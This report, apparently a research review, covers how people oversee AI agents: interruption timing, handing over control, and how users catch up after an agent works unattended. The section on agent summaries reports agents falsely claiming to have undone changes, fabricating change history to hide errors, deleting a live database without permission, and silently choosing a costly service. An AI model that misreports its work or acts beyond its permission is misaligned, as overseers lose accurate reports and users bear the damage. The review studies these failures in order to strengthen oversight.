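Agents would spare users some of these approvals by asking fewer, better-timed questions. Huq and colleagues used the 400 sessions to train models to predict, before each action, whether the user was about to intervene. They report that training raised accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, but much of that gain came from a low starting point. Before training, the larger model predicted an intervention at most steps, although users intervened at only 37 of the 251 test steps. A rule that always predicted "no intervention" was right 85.3% of the time, as often as the best trained model.

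The trained models did better than that rule at finding some interventions, but each caught only 8 of the 37. An agent that asked the user only when such a model predicted an intervention would carry on through most of the moments when the user would have stepped in.

In a live test, 16 people used an agent with versions of the smaller model and rated it, on average, 36.8% higher than CowPilot had been rated earlier. Only four had used both agents, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random. The result suggests that users like fewer interruptions, but it does not show that the agent asked at the right times, because a user who is never asked may not know what they missed.

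### Explicit handover or fluid sharing?

In an explicit handover, one side has control until someone presses a button or answers a question. In fluid sharing, both can act whenever they like. Fluid sharing saves effort and suits people who discover their preferences as they watch. Explicit handover makes it clear whose turn it is and gives the product a definite moment to protect a password or list what has changed, but it adds waiting at steps 3 and 5. Most Magentic-UI participants found that a red dot clearly marked tasks that needed their input, though some found it confusing.

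None of these studies compared the two directly. CowPilot comes closest to fluid sharing, but it still has pause and resume buttons, and its good results came with a clear boundary between the agent's steps and the person's. The researchers also didn't measure how often users were wrong about who was in control, so the success rates don't show which is better.

The best arrangement is probably different for taking control and for returning it. A person should be able to take control just by moving the mouse, because someone who is alarmed will reach for it before they look for a button. Returning control should require an explicit step, because only the user knows whether they have finished, and the user groups suggest that many haven't. When the user hands control back, the agent could list the changes it has recorded and ask about any that conflict with the original request. In the shopping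 session, it would then ask about Saturday before placing the order.

Silence can reasonably count as consent when the next step is to scroll or open a page, since the user loses only a few seconds if the agent is wrong. It should not count for a payment, a message to someone else or a deletion. CowPilot's five-second rule applies to all of these actions, so a user who looks away is treated as approving the next one, whatever it is.

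## How does a person catch up after an agent has worked unattended?

A user who shares a browser with an agent sees at least part of what it does, but one who starts an agent and then goes to a meeting or to bed sees none of it. *Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) describes a typical return. A builder asks a coding agent to make a worksheet generator keep line breaks in both the on-screen preview and the exported PDF. An hour later the agent reports that it is done, but it has fixed only the preview. The builder can easily find the agent's window, but it is harder to remember the exact request, notice that half of it wasn't done, and decide what to tell the agent next.

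### What the returning user has to work out

The user needs to know what the agent did, what state things are in now, what is still pending and which assumptions the agent made. These needs fit Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, though not one to one.

| Question | Level | Answer in the worksheet example |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Perceiving | It changed the code for the preview |
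| What state are things in now? | Perceiving | The preview keeps line breaks and the PDF does not |
| What did the agent assume? | Understanding | Perhaps that the PDF would follow the preview |
| What is still pending? | Projecting | The export needs its own fix before anyone uses it |

A pilot's instruments show what is happening now, and the pilot rarely forgets the destination. A returning user has to perceive events that are already over, and may have forgotten part of the goal. A user who doesn't remember the goal can't reach the second level. For example, the builder could read every changed line and still not notice that the export was missing.

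Hapuarachchi and Edwards propose counting a person's return to a task as correct only if the person knows what the task was for, describes the agent's changes and chooses a suitable next instruction. This is stricter than asking whether the person feels up to date.

### Evidence from before AI agents

Researchers describe people who have lost track of a task they handed to automation as "out of the loop". Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought people lost awareness most likely because they had moved from actively processing information to passively receiving it. The size of the loss depended heavily on how much control a person kept.

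Those participants were present the whole time. A user who is away processes even less, so the loss is probably at least as great, although the experiment did not test absence. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined one remedy from this line of research, an intermediate level of automation that keeps the operator involved. Keeping a user involved is difficult while they are asleep, unless the agent stops and waits at chosen points.

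The second body of evidence concerns people returning to their own unfinished work. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed 10,000 recorded sessions of 85 programmers. The programmers started coding within a minute in only 10% of sessions, and started editing without first looking elsewhere in the code in only 7%. According to *Programmer, Interrupted*, a Game Developer article on the same research, programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to start editing again after an interruption.

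Some programmers made it easier to return to interrupted work by deliberately leaving an error in the code that would stop them at the right place, according to a list of findings quoted in the blog post *the cost of interrupting someone analysed* (2013). Programmers treated a diff, which lists the lines added and removed, as a last resort for recovering where they were. A diff is one of the main things a coding agent gives its user.

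These figures measure when people started typing, and some of the delay may have had nothing to do with remembering. But the programmers had an advantage over someone returning to an agent, because they had written the code themselves and it had not changed while they were away.

People may also underestimate how much leaving a task disrupts their work. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (2021) summarises a study in which programmers thought interruptions by others were more disruptive than the ones they chose themselves, when in fact the self-chosen ones were more disruptive. Starting an agent and turning to something else is a self-chosen interruption.

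DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, tested whether software could help programmers resume interrupted work. They surveyed 371 programmers, who relied heavily on notes, and then interrupted 15 professional developers during small programming tasks. When they returned, some developers had only their notes, while others also had an automatic record of their recent activity, either chronological or summarised. Developers with either kind of record completed tasks at nearly twice the rate of those with only notes, although with so few people the difference could be partly chance.

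In interviews for *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026), developers said they had to get the structure of the code back into their heads at the start of each session. In later interviews, they confirmed that this was still true when they worked with agents.

### What background agents return in 2026

A coding agent typically leaves a closing message, a set of code changes, a log of its actions and the results of any tests it ran. The code changes show what is different in the files, but not the reasons or anything the agent did elsewhere. Test results show whether the tested behaviour works. The log is the most complete record, but few people have time to read it.

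*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which coding agents produced about 34 to 47 tokens, or word fragments, per second, while an average adult reads about five. At those rates, an hour of continuous output would take six to nine hours to read. Agents spend part of their time waiting for commands to finish, so the real gap is smaller, but it still forces users to choose what to read.

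Many users also have more than one agent to catch up with. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers at their own organisation, Microsoft, who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Participants typically ran three at a time and estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time working this way. One gave small jobs to as many as 20 cloud sessions.

All 14 participants found that keeping track of their agents took a lot of effort. One could not remember what they had told the first agent by the time they came back to it. Seven kept written files of decisions and results, partly to give to the next agent. Participants often did not notice that an agent was waiting for an answer or had hit an error until they returned to it. Participants in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of short waits for agents, also ran several agents at once, and one described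 "skipping between conversations" to follow them.

Status labels help a user choose which agent to look at first, but they can be out of date. Hapuarachchi and Edwards found that a label in their own software still read "working" after the agent had finished. They also designed the software to paste a drafted instruction into the agent's window without sending it, because the window might be showing a login or an ordinary command line instead of the agent. Sending the instruction there would be a mode error, much like typing text into an editor that expects commands.

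Users look for shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and some of them treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In the worksheet example, all the tests could pass because none of them opens a PDF.

Research tasks can leave far more to catch up on. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers whose agents worked for between a few minutes and more than 19 hours. Participants reported spending between half an hour and more than two hours making sense of the results. All 12 had trouble working out what the agent had decided and why. One had checked that the agent followed the plan, and only later found a mistake in how it had carried it out. Another discovered by accident that the agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead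 of 2,000.

### Do users understand what they come back to?

Three experiments from 2026 address this question, but only one measured whether users were right. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) gave eight people the records of two finished agent runs. In one run, the agent trained an image classifier, and in the other it refined instructions for answering medical questions. Each participant viewed one run in a standard dashboard and the other in AgentGUI, which separates the agent's reasoning from its actions and shows how long each step took. They then answered 14 or 15 questions about each run.

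Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and got 93% right instead of 80%. One score of 50% with the dashboard accounted for part of the difference in accuracy. The questions asked about facts in the record, such as what the agent had produced and where the time went, and the researchers told participants where to look. The experiment therefore mainly tested the first level of situation awareness. The participants also hadn't set the tasks themselves, so they had no goal of their own to recover.

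Suh and colleagues tested a more realistic return to an agent's unattended work. Each of their 14 participants supplied two research goals, and an agent worked on each for 84 minutes on average, producing about 170 items such as papers, hypotheses and experiments. Participants then had 20 minutes to review each run, once with a chat window and a file viewer, and once with Atlas. Atlas adds a tree that starts from the goal and branches wherever the agent chose between directions, including the directions it postponed or rejected.

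The chat log described the same rejected directions, but participants often missed them. This resembles the cockpit finding that information on a display does not help if nobody notices it. Participants rated their understanding of the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Eight used the rejected or postponed directions as a list of things to try next, which suggests that the tree helped at the third level.

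However, ratings can't show whether participants understood the runs correctly. A clear picture can make people confident about decisions they have misread. In their own research, 13 of the 14 participants skimmed agent work for what looked important, and only seven compared the results with the original goal.

Long and colleagues tested a dashboard that shows which agents are running, finished or waiting, and gives a short summary of each session. Sixteen people worked on small programming tasks for 20 minutes with the dashboard and 20 minutes without it. They finished 63% more tasks per minute with the dashboard, and their rating of how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2 out of 7. Their ratings of how much control they had and how successfully they redirected the agents hardly changed. Because participants stayed at their desks throughout, the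 experiment tested how well people keep up with agents and gives only indirect evidence about catching up after time away.

### Why an agent's own summary is a weak substitute for watching

Users with little time tend to read the agent's summary. In interviews by Long and colleagues, one participant found long logs overwhelming and asked agents for summaries instead, and another read the agents' notes rather than the code. But the model that did the work also writes the summary, usually from the same conversation. If the work relied on the false assumption that the PDF would follow the preview, the summary will contain the same mistake. The Royal Majesty's position alarm failed for a similar reason. The two positions it compared were calculated from the same speed and heading.

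An accurate summary can also leave out what matters. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small development project. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and did not mention the price. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. The agent had apparently made an assumption without treating it as a decision, and an agent is unlikely to report a choice it did not identify as a decision.

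Some agents' reports of their work are false. In an earlier case, an agent falsely claimed that it had undone its change to a configuration file and that a diff showed no changes. The developer could have caught this by running the diff. In another case, an agent fabricated part of a project's change history to hide its errors, so even a record can mislead if the agent can rewrite it. Mittal and colleagues list agents misrepresenting their actions among the failures users reported.

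Such complaints don't show how often summaries are wrong. Agents also report their own failures. The Replit agent that deleted a live database told its user it had done so without permission, as Wang and colleagues note. To a returning user, a true report and a false one look the same on the screen.

Asking the agent more questions only partly solves this. Suh and colleagues point out that follow-up questions work when users know what they want to find, but a returning user often doesn't know which decisions to ask about.

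### The same hour as a summary and as a record

Suppose the worksheet agent ends with this message: "Worksheets now keep their line breaks. I updated the text handling, and all 12 tests pass." The table compares this message with a record of the same hour that lists state changes, decisions and open items.

| | Summary | Record |
|---|---|---|
| State changes | The text handling is updated | The preview file changed; the export file did not |
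| Tests | All 12 pass | All 12 pass; none of them exports a PDF |
| Decisions and assumptions | None mentioned | The agent assumed that the export uses the preview's text handling, and did not check |
| Open items | None mentioned | Nobody has exported a PDF since the change; the agent's request to install a PDF reader is waiting for an answer |

Nothing in the summary is clearly false, since worksheets do keep their line breaks in the preview. But a builder who reads only the summary would probably tell the agent to publish the new version, while one who reads the record would answer the waiting request and ask for a test export. By Hapuarachchi and Edwards's criterion, only the second builder has returned correctly.

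Some rows of the record are more reliable than others. The harness can list the changed files, test results and unanswered requests without the model's input, but only the model can supply its assumptions, so that row has the same weakness as the summary. Fixed headings still help a little, because a reader is more likely to ask about an empty "assumptions" row than about a sentence missing from a paragraph.

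A record based only on project files would have missed the expensive database, so the record also needs to cover what the agent did outside the project, such as starting services, sending messages and committing money. Given the case of the fabricated history, the harness should keep the record where the agent cannot edit it.

The user's original request belongs at the top of the record, in the user's own words, because a restatement by the agent might have left out a detail such as "and the exported PDF". Someone returning to three agents would want to see the open items next, because work can't continue until they are answered.

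A record takes longer to read than a two-sentence summary, and the summary may be enough for a small change that is easy to undo. Reading the record is most worthwhile when the next instruction would publish something, spend money or delete data.

### Which forms of catch-up have researchers tested?

| Form of catch-up | What researchers have tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic record of the user's own activity | Developers completed tasks at nearly twice the rate with it (DeLine and Parnin) | Whether it helps with work an agent did |
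| Organised view of a finished run | Users found facts faster and more accurately (Zhao and colleagues) | Whether users identify assumptions or choose a better next step |
| Tree of the agent's decisions | Users rated their understanding higher (Suh and colleagues) | Whether their understanding was correct |
| Dashboard with session summaries | Users finished more tasks and rated their awareness higher (Long and colleagues) | Whether it helps after a real absence |
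| Check by a second model before the user returns | Agents completed more tasks (Zhao and colleagues) | Whether users understand the result better |
| Fixed place for each piece of work | Nothing yet (Hapuarachchi and Edwards) | Whether it helps anyone but its designers |
| Record of changes, decisions and open items | Some of its parts, in the tools above | The whole record against a prose summary |

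Zhao and colleagues had small models produce 15 files from a made-up patient's records. A second model compared the work with the task and sent it back if something was missing. One such check raised one model's completion rate from 44% to 78%, and the strongest model's from 92% to 98%. The scoring counted only whether the files existed. A check like this could have caught the missing PDF fix before the builder came back, if the second model had looked at the export itself and not at the agent's message.

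Hapuarachchi and Edwards propose giving each piece of agent work a fixed place, a desk in a virtual room. They hope that returning to a familiar spot will remind users what they meant to do there. They plan to compare the room with a list of clearly named sessions and with a flat layout, all giving access to the same evidence. Participants would return after a short break and again the next day, to agents that had asked a question, left a fix incomplete or made an unexpected change.

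Hapuarachchi and Edwards give reasons the idea may fail. A familiar desk could make people feel that they understand work they haven't checked. They also cite an experiment in which walking through a doorway into a new room made people forget things, and going back to the first room did not restore the memory.
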